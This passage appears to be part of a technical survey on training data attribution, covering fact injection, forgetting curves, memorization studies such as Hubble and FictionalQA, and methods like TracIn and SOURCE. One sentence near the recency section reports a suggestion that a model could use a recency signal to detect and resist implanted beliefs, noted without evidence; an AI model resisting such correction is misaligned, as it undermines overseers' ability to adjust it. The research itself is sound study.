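The learning rate accounts for the slower forgetting of duplicates at the latest checkpoint. In the constant-rate control, the decay constants for memorized duplicates were 0.29, 0.30 and 0.35 from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, so forgetting didn't slow down. The researchers conclude that the learning rate explains slower forgetting in general, but in the same control the decay constant for compositional probes on paraphrases fell from 0.30 to 0.22, so forgetting slowed there even at a constant rate.

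In another experiment, they kept each checkpoint's own learning rate and only reduced the batch to 128 sequences. The model gained more from each exposure and forgot faster. They estimated that memorized duplicates at the middle checkpoint would be completely forgotten after about 2.8 billion tokens, 37 times fewer than before. Most of that difference arose because each step covered a sixteenth as many tokens. Measured in steps, complete forgetting came 2.3 times sooner. Fine-tuning usually involves small batches, so an injected fact may fade after far less additional text there than in pretraining.

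### The hypothesis about rare natural facts

The researchers use these lines to explain why models know popular facts better than rare ones. If a fact reappears before the model has lost the gain from its last appearance, the gains accumulate until the model gives the right answer. If the gaps are longer than a limit they call the learnability threshold, the model loses each gain before the next one and never learns the fact, however long it trains.

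Using the figure of 105 billion tokens, a fact would need at least 14 evenly spaced mentions in 1.5 trillion tokens to stay above that threshold. This estimate is rough because the figure describes a passage that the model was trained on ten times in close succession. A passage that appeared once would better represent a rare fact, but the study reports no decay constants for that case. An exposure every 100 steps corresponds to about 3,600 mentions over 1.5 trillion tokens, so the researchers imitated a popular fact for a thousand steps and then removed it from the corpus.

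The researchers used the surrounding text, data order and optimizer of a real pretraining run, but all the facts they tracked were invented. They did not test whether the probability of natural facts rises and falls in the same way. They present the account of rare facts as a hypothesis and note that related facts or conflicting statements in the training data could move the threshold. For example, a page about Polish scientists may slow the forgetting of Marie Curie's birthplace, but OLMo's corpus contains no such support for the invented Zorgon.

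Kandpal and colleagues' results on natural facts only partly fit the idea of a sharp threshold. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of relevant documents, and BLOOM answered some questions about rare facts correctly, although some of those answers may have been guesses. Different facts could have different thresholds, which would make overall accuracy rise gradually even if each threshold were sharp.

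### Repetition and corpus size in Hubble

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to see what is left of an inserted text at the end of a whole pretraining run, which restarting a finished run for 2,500 steps can't show. Their main aim was to study the risks of memorizing private or copyrighted text. Training the whole suite took about 200,000 GPU hours.

The core of the suite is eight models, one for each combination of two model sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two corpus sizes (100 or 500 billion tokens of filtered web pages) and two versions of the data. The "standard" models read only web text. The "perturbed" models read the same text in nearly the same order, with extra documents spliced in between the ordinary ones. The inserted texts come from several sources:

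| Inserted text | Invented or real |
|---|---|
| Templated biographies of people such as Dora Sloan, with a birthplace, university, email address and so on | Invented, with plausible combinations drawn from a real database |
| Chats in which each speaker plays an assigned character | Written by people for research, with random usernames |
| Opening sentences of court records about applicants to the European Court of Human Rights | Real |
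| Passages from popular and unpopular old books, and from Wikipedia articles on recent events | Real |
| Questions and answers from benchmarks, including one about facts in the real world | Real |

Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear in the corpus 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. Together, the copies make up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts, so that the counts would be accurate. Because the counts were random, the texts with zero copies are a fair comparison group. If the model does better on texts with 16 copies than on texts with none, the copies are the cause.

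Memorization grew with the number of copies on nearly every task, and the 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. After 100 billion tokens of training with 16 copies of a biography, it could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when prompted with the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. Even a single copy of a benchmark question and its answer raised accuracy on some benchmarks, including the one about real-world facts.

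The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, which Wei and colleagues call dilution. A text with 16 copies appears once every 6 billion tokens on average in the smaller corpus and once every 31 billion in the larger one, so the model has five times as long to forget it between exposures. This agrees with the OLMo experiments, where the gains from repeated exposures accumulate only if the model sees the text again soon enough. But the larger run also has five times as many training steps on other text, so the two runs differ in more than spacing.

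Enlarging a corpus usually dilutes an injected fact more than a natural one. If researchers add 16 documents about an invented person, Dora Sloan, and then enlarge the corpus without adding more, those documents become a smaller share of it. A larger web crawl also brings in more pages about Marie Curie, so her birthplace stays about as frequent as before. A fixed number of injected documents therefore imitates a rare natural fact whose few sources are already all in the corpus. To imitate a well-known fact, the number of injected documents would have to grow with the corpus.

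The wording of the copies also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained further models on paraphrases that GPT-4.1 mini wrote of the invented biographies, and these models could still supply the personal details. When there were many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled more from a name alone if it had been trained on paraphrases rather than exact duplicates. This matches Allen-Zhu and Li's result with small models trained only on biographies, so the advantage of varied wording also holds when the biographies are mixed into 100 billion tokens of web text.

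A model that had read paraphrased exam questions with their answers failed to answer the original questions. Wei and colleagues also inserted puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, some as complete sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. Models tested in the other format did worse on the puzzles they had read than on new ones. Adding copies of the multiple-choice version even lowered accuracy on the sentence version. A model can thus memorize an inserted text well and still be unable to use it in a new format.

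The result also depends on how researchers test for memorization. On the Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus had a measurably lower loss after four copies. A stricter test, which requires the model to continue the passage word for word, showed a difference only at 16 copies or more.

### Texts inserted early or late

The timing of the inserted texts had a large effect on memorization. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. For two of them, all the texts were inserted in either the first or the second half of training, and for the other four, in a single quarter. The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter showed no memorization at the end, although some texts had up to 256 copies. Checkpoints from the middle of training show that models memorized inserted texts and then lost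 them. The model trained on the texts in the last quarter memorized more than one trained on the same texts spread over the whole run.

The Hubble models allow a rough check on OLMo's decay lines. For the OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, the lines for memorization probes at the middle and late checkpoints reach zero after 13 to 60 billion tokens. One Hubble model saw the texts in the first quarter of training, with 75 billion tokens still to come. The OLMo lines would predict complete forgetting over that span, and Hubble found nearly complete forgetting. This agreement is weak evidence because the two projects used different texts, tests and training settings. Still, Hubble gives the best evidence that the decay continues well past 1,500 steps.

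Wei and colleagues therefore advise placing sensitive text early in training. For injected facts, the finding implies that results depend partly on when the fact was injected. A fact added by fine-tuning comes after all the other training text and is usually tested soon afterwards, when the model has had the least time to forget it. A natural fact may have appeared mostly in the first half of pretraining, so whatever the model still knows of it has survived training on much other text. Timing may also mislead attribution methods.

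### Real and invented texts within Hubble

Hubble comes closer than the OLMo study to comparing invented and natural material, because it inserted both kinds into the same models' training data at controlled frequencies. When prompted with most of an invented biography or a real court record, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus supplied the missing personal details almost perfectly if the training data contained 16 copies of the text. Accuracy fell for both kinds when the prompt included less of the text.

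Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize passages from popular books better than those from obscure ones, because the web contains more discussion of popular books. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter models showed only a slight one. The lack of related text about invented people might therefore matter less than it seems, but memorizing a passage word for word is different from learning a fact, and related text may help much more with learning facts.

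Researchers chose and injected all of these texts, including the real ones, and set the number of copies. Nearly all the runs used exact duplicates. Hubble therefore compares invented text with real text, but it doesn't compare injected facts with naturally acquired ones, which reach a model in many wordings and at an unknown rate. Wei and colleagues use the randomized insertions to test methods that guess whether a text was in the training data. The methods could barely distinguish texts inserted once from texts left out.

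The chats show that a model can learn something that no inserted text states. Each speaker had a character, such as a person with certain hobbies, which the chat reflected but did not list. When the test gave the model a username and ten characters to choose from, it did about as well as guessing. When the test instead gave a character and ten usernames, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus chose correctly 34% of the time on chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing.

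### Facts or style in FictionalQA

Hubble's zero-copy texts, which were left out of training, show whether inserting other texts helps a model on material like them. The perturbed models did no better than the standard ones on held-out benchmark questions, apart from small gains on two benchmarks. The OLMo experiments had no held-out passages, because the researchers injected all 120. These passages made up less than 0.06% of the training sequences during the injection period, so a broad change in the model is unlikely, but part of each gain could still come from learning the style of such passages.

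*FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem directly and found it was large. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 events. For each event, the model wrote a sheet of names, places, dates and reasons, then 15 documents based on it: news reports, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. The prompts told it to avoid science fiction, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues see as a weakness of the OLMo passages. GPT-4o also wrote questions about each document. The researchers discarded duplicates and any question GPT-4o could answer without the document, leaving 3,036.

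Kirchenbauer and colleagues continued training released base versions of Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, rather than pretraining a model from scratch. They trained on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. When they raised the invented share to 50% or 100%, the models memorized the invented documents word for word without ever improving on related documents.

They divided the material in several ways to compare documents used in training with documents held out. In the document split, every event appears in training, but one document of each style about each event is held out. In the event split, all the material about a third of the events is held out. If a model learns facts one by one, it should improve only on questions about the events in training.

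The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on four-option multiple-choice questions before and after training on the event split.

| Questions about | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in training (1,984 questions) | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events held out (1,052 questions) | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about. Its gain was half a point larger on events it had read about, but with so few questions, that difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points and could be due to chance. A control model that continued training only on web text did not improve, so the invented documents caused the gain, but mostly without teaching the model the facts in question.

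For example, one held-out question asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, and the options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Before training, the model preferred "tie". Afterwards it chose Thomas Bright, but a reader who had never heard of the phenomenon would also choose him because he is the only person on the list.

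The multiple-choice options are part of the reason. Kirchenbauer and colleagues took the wrong options from the answers to other questions and used a small model to choose those that seemed to match the right answer in grammatical form, but it often chose badly. "Western and Eastern" appears as an option in almost a third of the questions, and more than a quarter of the trained model's improvement comes from questions where it first preferred that option and later dropped it. Even without those questions, the trained model learned similar shares of the rest, 21% of those about events in its training data and 19% of those about held-out events.

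Kirchenbauer and colleagues then looked for signs that the gains had different causes in the two groups, and found none. They took the questions that the model had first got wrong and measured how many it later got right. For events in training, the rate was 35% if the answer appears word for word in the source document and 12% otherwise. For held-out events, whose documents the model had never read, the rates were 32% and 12%. The gap between verbatim answers and the others must therefore come from the questions and answers themselves. Perhaps answers that GPT-4o copied from its own text are usually names, which are easy to recognize as the right kind of answer.

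Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the transfer either, because the held-out questions that the model learned shared no more words or names with the material it had read than the other questions did. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models learned mainly from general patterns in the invented documents and less from separate facts, though they can't identify the patterns. The models may have learned in the same order as those of Zucchet and colleagues, which first learned which values an attribute can have and only later which person has which value. Training in FictionalQA may have stopped before the later phase was far along, since the main experiments ran for about 500 steps and the model read each document fewer than five times.

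There are some signs that the models did learn facts. Loss on held-out documents fell slightly further when training included other documents about the same event than when it included none. Accuracy also rose more in the splits where the model had read about every event.

The fact sheets improved question answering the least, although they list the facts most plainly and the model's loss on them fell almost to zero. This seems to support the other evidence that varied wording helps, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. There are only 100 sheets, and with the share of invented text fixed at 5%, the model saw them many more times than the longer collection of documents.

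Kirchenbauer and colleagues used natural facts in this study only as a check, measuring the models' loss on the answers to TriviaQA questions during training. The loss rose slightly, as it also did with web text alone. The invented documents therefore made the models better at questions about invented events but not at trivia in general. The check did not test whether models learn real facts from web pages in the same way, with general patterns first and individual facts later.

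Kirchenbauer and colleagues also leave open whether their documents would have any visible effect in a full pretraining run, where their share might fall from 5% to 0.0005% or less. Hubble's inserted texts had clear effects at 0.08% or less of the training data, but with up to 256 identical copies of a text. None of the three studies tested a fact that appears in a few dozen varied documents spread over a trillion tokens, which is how a model would encounter many of the facts it learns naturally.

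## When a fact enters training and how that affects attribution

Hubble's timed insertions show that when a fact is injected affects how much of it the model retains, yet most tests of attribution methods inject their facts at the very end, by fine-tuning a finished model. Natural facts are usually spread throughout pretraining, because developers shuffle the text. Pages that give Marie Curie's birthplace, for example, come up at random points from the first step to the last, at both high and low learning rates, and so do pages about recent events.

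### One text at two learning rates

TracIn, in its step-by-step form, multiplies the dot product of the document's and the query's gradients by the learning rate at the step when the model trained on the document. Suppose a model trains on the same text twice, once early in the run at a learning rate of 0.001 and once near the end at 0.0001, and the dot product is 50 both times. The early copy lowers the loss on the query by 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, and the late copy lowers it by 0.005. If both gains last until the end of training, leaving out the early copy would raise the final loss on the query ten times as much as leaving out the late one, which matches the ratio of their TracIn scores.

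Suppose that the training between the two copies undoes 95% of the early gain. The early copy then lowers the final loss by only 0.0025, half as much as the late copy. Its TracIn score is still 0.05, because TracIn measures the fall in loss when the model trains on the copy. The other 0.0475 appears as negative scores for the documents used in training while the gain was being lost. A document can therefore have a high TracIn score and almost no effect on the finished model.

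In practice, researchers add up gradient products at a few saved checkpoints, or use only the last one. The table assumes one checkpoint from the early period and one from the late period, with a gradient product of 50 at each.

| Quantity | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step TracIn | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| TracIn summed over the two checkpoints | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| TracIn at the last checkpoint only | 0.005 | 0.005 |
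| Rise in final loss without this copy, if the model forgets nothing | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Rise in final loss without this copy, if the model forgets 95% of the early gain | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

The checkpoint sum gives both copies the same score because the formula doesn't include when the model read each one. Pruthi and colleagues assume that the model reads every example once between each pair of checkpoints. In pretraining, it may read a document only once in the whole run, so the sum also credits the document for parts of training in which the model didn't read it. They suggest interpreting the score as the influence a document would have had if the model had read it at every checkpoint.

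They also regard the loss of order as an improvement in one sense, because another run would use a different order. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* agrees that the checkpoint version comes closer to a document's expected influence over many runs. This reasoning holds up well for shuffled pretraining text, where the position of a particular Curie article is random, but not for facts injected by fine-tuning, which come after pretraining in every run.

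### Dependence on the saved checkpoints

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) observes that many users keep only the last checkpoint because each extra one requires more resources. Influence functions also use only the final parameters. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that the training path contains information that is lost in the final checkpoint, since data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it. They leave open which practical decisions need that information.

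Using more checkpoints helps only if they come from the right points in training. Pruthi and colleagues compared checkpoint scores with step-by-step scores on a classifier of handwritten digits. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, and checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast were more informative than evenly spaced ones. Late in training, the loss flattens and its gradients become small. On a larger image classifier, an early checkpoint mostly identified mislabelled deer and frogs, while one from the middle of training identified mislabelled trucks.

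The same team found that weighting all checkpoints equally made little difference, and took this as a reason to ignore the learning rate. But their classifier trained on every image 270 times, at every learning rate in the schedule, so no image appeared only early or only late in training. The result is therefore weak evidence about a document that a language model trains on only once.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make attribution estimates less accurate for language models. Akyürek and colleagues' TracIn scores on real facts changed by 14 points of MRR when they switched from fine-tuning to pretraining checkpoints. Checkpoints are harder to choose for a natural fact than for an injected one, because researchers know when the model learned an injected fact and can save checkpoints around that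 time. For example, if the loss on a natural fact such as Curie's birthplace falls from 7 to 0.5 in the first fifth of a run and hardly moves afterwards, checkpoints from the second half cover almost none of the learning that TracIn is supposed to divide among documents.

### Leaving a document out of one step

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use a definition of influence in which timing matters. They take one particular run, with its starting parameters and its exact sequence of batches, and ask how the final loss on a query would change if document z had been missing from the batch at step s and everything else had stayed the same. Hara and colleagues had proposed this definition in 2019. An exact answer requires repeating the rest of the run for every document, so researchers use an approximation:

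$$L(q,\theta'_T)-L(q,\theta_T)\;\approx\;\eta_s\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

Here θ_T and θ′_T are the final parameters with and without the document, and H_k is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step k. The document's gradient, multiplied by the learning rate, is the change the document made to the parameters when the model trained on it. Each later step multiplies that change by I − η_kH_k, which usually shrinks it. The query's gradient at the end of training measures how much the remaining change affects the query. People call this calculation unrolling because it follows a change through every later step.

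With a single parameter and a curvature of 2, each later step at a learning rate of 0.001 multiplies the change by 0.998. After 1,500 such steps, about 5% of the change is left, as in the example above. At a learning rate of 0.0001, 74% would be left after the same number of steps. A high learning rate makes an early document's own step larger, but if the rate stays high, later steps erase its effect faster. This agrees with the OLMo experiments, in which the falling learning rate accounted for most of the slower forgetting late in pretraining.

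Similar documents later in the run also reduce an early document's influence. Wang and colleagues approximate H_k with products of the gradients of the documents in each batch, so the formula subtracts more from z's influence the more z's gradient overlaps with those of later documents. Their example is an early text about quantum computing, which matters less to the final model if many texts on the subject follow. The model still knows about quantum computing, but it would have learned the same things without the early text.

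An article about Marie Curie seen early in training can lose most of its influence even as the model's knowledge of her birthplace gets stronger, because later documents repeat the fact. An invented passage that appears only once has no later documents to replace it, so it loses influence only to the extent that unrelated text overwrites it. The two kinds of fact could therefore show the same fall in influence for different reasons.

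To make the calculation practical, Wang and colleagues work backwards from the last training step and store a compressed vector for each document that contains everything in the formula except the query's gradient. On a digit classifier small enough to retrain, their estimates ranked images much as retraining did, while influence functions correlated only very weakly with retraining. Influence functions also gave an image the same score whether the researchers removed it from the last pass over the data or from every pass.

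They then applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile. Average influence on the final model was very high for a short period at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. They attribute the high early values to large gradients, and the later rise to the last documents having fewer later documents to replace them.

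These scores are divided by the learning rate to make batches comparable. If the rate falls tenfold during a run, a late document needs a tenfold higher score to have the same actual influence as an early one. The rise at the end therefore shows that late text has more influence per unit of learning rate, but not necessarily more in the actual run. The scores also concern the loss on general text, with no separate result for facts. The phases have some independent support from a training experiment, in which selecting better batches only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting them throughout.

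In one case that bears on fact tracing, researchers trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for three epochs and used an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game as the query. After the second and third epochs, the identical training passage had the highest influence score. After the first, a passage on the history of war outranked it, because the identical passage was in a phase of low influence. A benchmark that requires the identical passage to rank first would count this as an error, although the ranking may well be correct.

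### Unrolling training in segments

Unrolling every training step requires a record of the whole run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SOURCE, a method that needs only a handful of checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient, the Hessian and the learning rate as constant within each one. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes SOURCE as also treating these quantities as independent from step to step.

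Take a direction in which the loss has curvature σ, and a segment of K steps at learning rate η. SOURCE uses two factors:

$$\underbrace{e^{-\eta K\sigma}}_{\text{share of an earlier change that survives}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}}_{\text{weight of a document read in this segment}}$$

With a learning rate η of 0.001, K = 1,500 steps and curvature σ = 2, the surviving share is e⁻³, or about 5%. The weight approaches 1/σ, the value influence functions use, when curvature is high, and ηK, the learning rate times the number of steps, when it is low. Influence functions are roughly the special case of a single segment.

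For a model that trained first on one dataset and then on another, SOURCE computes a first-stage document's effect and multiplies it by the share that remains after the second stage. Influence functions can't separate the stages because they treat the final parameters as the best fit to both datasets combined, even if the second stage has made the model worse on the first dataset.

Bae and colleagues retrained models on random halves of the training data and checked how well each attribution method predicted the results. In the two-stage tests, a classifier learned images from several sources and then images from another, such as digits rotated by a different angle. The researchers asked which first-stage images affected the final model's answers on second-stage images. The SOURCE method did better than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn in these tests and on models stopped after only three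 passes over the data.

This kind of test suits a fact injected by fine-tuning, where a researcher may want to know how much the pretraining text helped. But the two-stage tests all used images, and the largest model in the study had 120 million parameters. All the methods, including SOURCE, were much less accurate at predicting the effect of leaving out a single example. The effect of one document among many that support a natural fact is just as hard to predict.

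### How far the estimates can be trusted

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared estimates of this kind with the true effect of leaving a document out of one training step, measured by retraining. They divide the error into three parts. One comes from using a formula that doesn't match how the model was trained, another from treating the effect of removal as linear, and a small remainder from things like hardware rounding.

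The most important mismatch is the optimizer. The formulas above assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters directly along the gradient. Most modern models use AdamW, which scales each parameter's step using running averages of the gradient and its square. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true influence for some of their models, all trained with AdamW. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

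| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

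The abstract reports improvements of 10% to over 300%. The largest relative gain, 500%, is in the first row, where even the better formula is almost useless. The SGD formula did better by similar margins on models trained with SGD, so the gain comes from matching the formula to the optimizer.

After this correction, most of the remaining error comes from the linear approximation. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps that follow the document. In the GPT-2 experiments, doubling the training text lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96, judging by the batch size. This lowered the AdamW formula's correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 0.00001. OLMo's first 1.5 trillion tokens take about 360,000 steps, and nobody knows how accurate the approximation would be over that many steps.

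On the small image networks, the ranking of documents within a batch became almost perfect for batches very near the end of training. Injected-fact benchmarks thus test these methods where they should work best, because the injected documents come last and often at a low learning rate. A good result on these benchmarks is weak evidence that the methods work for a natural fact the model learned in the first tenth of pretraining. Deng and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the error for each document without retraining. The estimates had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the measured error on the image networks. If the method held up on language models, researchers could use it to identify early documents with unreliable scores.

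### A mark of recency in the hidden states

A model's hidden states also reflect when it learned a fact. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on facts about 16,000 historical figures, replacing each name with a random string so that the model couldn't draw on pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and trained on one group after another. After training, they asked the model about the strings in a question format it hadn't seen and averaged its hidden states for each group. The six averages, projected onto a suitable plane, lay almost on a straight line in the order of training.

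A probe trained to separate the first group from the last was right more than 90% of the time on people it hadn't seen. A model trained in two stages, then fine-tuned to state which stage a string came from, was right about 80% of the time on new strings. Matching the groups for the size of the hidden states or the model's confidence didn't remove the signal.

The signal mostly follows the latest exposure. When the researchers trained on one group again as a seventh stage, its average moved to the recent end of the line. More passes over a group also moved it that way, so its position reflects both recency and the amount of training. Recency can't fully explain the signal, because after 30 further passes over all six groups mixed together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal disappeared when the researchers mixed the groups from the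 start.

The lines from separate fine-tuning runs were roughly parallel, which suggests that the direction already existed in the pretrained model. Whether that direction encodes anything about the order of pretraining is unknown. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, the facts were simple, and each stage was a single block of similar data, unlike shuffled web text.

Recency is a possible confound in comparisons of injected and natural facts, because a probe that separates the two groups may be detecting only that one group came last. Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe avoided this problem because they implanted true facts as well as false ones. Similarity methods could have a related bias, since a document and a query about a late fact would share the mark of recency. Nobody seems to have measured this bias, but it is probably small, as the plane containing most of the difference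 between the six groups accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the hidden states. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model could use the mark to detect and resist implanted beliefs, but they have no evidence that models use it without being fine-tuned to do so.

### Three effects that look alike

An attribution method may rank a recently injected document above every document from pretraining. This ranking could be correct, if documents seen late in training do have more influence, or it could be an error in the method. The model's good recall of the fact doesn't show which explanation is right, and each needs to be tested with its own comparison.

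| Possible effect | Comparison that would show it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers late facts better | Recall of similar facts after early and late exposure | Strong, from Hubble's timed insertions and the OLMo forgetting curves |
| A late document has more causal influence | Rise in the final loss after leaving out an early or a late document | Partial, from Wang and colleagues' estimates, which they divided by the learning rate |
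| A method overstates late documents | The method's scores against the true influence of early and late documents | None found; Deng and colleagues show only that late documents are ranked more accurately |

A model can remember a fact well even if the latest document stating it had little influence, as with the forty Curie articles. Some attribution methods would probably underestimate the influence of late documents, because a passage that the model has just memorized has a small gradient at the final checkpoint. Step-by-step TracIn overestimates the influence of early documents that the model later forgets, as in the worked example.

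### A schedule closer to natural exposure

To imitate a natural fact, researchers would scatter its documents at random over a whole pretraining run, word each one differently, and train the model on each document once. Random placement reproduces the uneven gaps of real data. A fact with 50 supporting documents almost always appears in the last tenth of a run, since the chance that all 50 fall outside it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A fact with 5 documents is absent from that last tenth 59% of the time. Evenly spaced copies, or a block of copies at the end, would remove this difference between common and rare facts.

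Where the order of the training data is public, as it is for OLMo, researchers could give an invented fact the same training schedule as a real one. They would find the documents that state an obscure person's birthplace, note the steps at which the model trained on them, and insert documents about an invented person at the same steps. Both facts would then have the same number of exposures, at the same learning rates and with the same amount of text afterwards. The researchers would also need to save checkpoints throughout the run, more often early on, when most of the drop in loss occurs.

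Teams that can only fine-tune can partly imitate pretraining. They can mix the injected documents thinly into a large amount of ordinary web text, avoid repeated passes, lower the learning rate as pretraining does, and keep training on ordinary text long after the last injected document before they test the model. The model would still have learned the injected facts later than everything it learned in pretraining. Adding some real facts that the model doesn't know, on the same schedule, would at least show whether a difference between injected and natural facts arises because the injected facts are invented or because the model learned them later.

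## Retraining with and without the documents

Most of the benchmarks described so far grade an attribution method by whether it finds the documents that state a fact. For injected facts, Akyürek and colleagues assume that these documents also taught the model the fact. But a model may be trained on an article that gives Marie Curie's birthplace and still answer correctly because of forty other articles, or because it tends to answer "Warsaw" when asked about Polish scientists. To find out whether the article mattered, researchers have to retrain the model without it and ask the same question.

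### Removing one document or a group

Let B(D, ξ) be some measure of a model's behaviour after training on the documents D with random seed ξ, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the documents. The effect of removing a set of documents S is then

$$\tau(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[B(D,\xi)-B(D\setminus S,\xi)\big],$$

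where 𝔼 is the average over seeds. In leave-one-out retraining, S is a single document. In group removal, it is a larger set, such as every document that states a fact or the thousand documents that an attribution method ranks highest. A method passes a group-removal test if removing its top documents does more damage than removing the same number of documents chosen at random or by another method.

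The result depends on what the model trains on instead. If researchers remove a tenth of the documents and keep the number of training steps the same, the model reads each remaining document about 11% more often. If they keep the number of passes the same, the model trains for fewer steps. The two main experiments below keep the number of steps fixed.

Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the training mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate of the effect of one doesn't justify a claim about another. For instance, influence functions could be exactly right about the effect of a tiny change in a document's weight and still be wrong about the effect of removing it.

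### The linear datamodeling score

Group removal usually tests only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which the *TRAK* paper defines, tests all of a method's scores at once. Researchers draw m random subsets S₁ to Sₘ of the training data, often half its size, and train models on each. They record an output f(q, Sⱼ) for the query, such as the log-odds of the right answer. The attribution method predicts this output by adding up its scores for the documents in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation ρ between the real outputs and the predictions:

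$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(q,S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{z\in S_j}\text{score}(z,q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

Take a training set of four documents and a query about Curie's birthplace. Document A is a biography that states it, and an attribution method gives it a score of 4. Document B is a museum page that states it too, with a score of 2. Document C is an article about other scientists from Warsaw, with a score of 1, and document D is a cake recipe, with a score of 0. There are six ways to choose half of the documents, and the log-odds below are invented:

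| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-odds of "Warsaw" after training | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 1 | 2.2 | 3 |
| A and C | 5 | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| A and D | 4 | 3 | 2.1 | 4 |
| B and C | 3 | 4 | 2.3 | 2 |
| B and D | 2 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| C and D | 1 | 6 | −2.0 | 6 |

The differences between the two ranks are 2, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 10. There are no ties, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6·10/(6·35), or about 0.71. The correlation is below 1 because the method adds the scores of A and B, although the two documents mostly repeat each other. The method also predicts that C and D together are only slightly worse than B and D, but this doesn't lower the correlation, because the LDS compares only ranks.

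The *TRAK* paper trains five models on each of 100 random halves of the training data. By this measure, the TRAK method scored 0.41 on a classifier that sorts images into ten classes and 0.59 on a language model that judges whether a sentence answers a question. It needed an ensemble of 100 models to reach these scores.

The LDS is a much easier test for a single-source injected fact than for a well-known natural one. About half of the random subsets lack the injected fact's one source document. If every model trained on that document gives the answer a higher probability than every model that was not, a method that gives the source a positive score and everything else zero would reach an LDS of about 0.87 over 100 subsets. For a natural fact with forty supporting documents, the chance that a random half contains none of them is about one in a trillion. Every model has trained on roughly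 twenty of them and probably gives the right answer, so the LDS measures how well a method predicts small differences in confidence.

### Noise between random seeds

Two models trained on the same documents with different seeds give different answers to some questions. Yu and colleagues measured this on FTRACE-TREX, the benchmark of real facts from Wikipedia. They picked 50 facts that one fine-tuned model answered correctly, then repeated the fine-tuning on the same data with eight new seeds. The new models answered between 80% and 92% of the 50 questions correctly, averaging 86%. Part of the drop from 100% comes from the selection, because some of the first model's correct answers were lucky.

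*TRAK* reports an earlier experiment of the same kind, which took the original model's 100% as the baseline. Models retrained without the documents that TRAK ranked highest for 50 facts answered 34% fewer of the questions. The drop was 10% without BM25's choices and 12% without the annotated supporting documents. If new seeds alone lowered those models' scores by about 14 points, the shortfall Yu and colleagues measured, they could account for the entire drops for BM25 and the supporting documents, but TRAK's would still be around 20 points.

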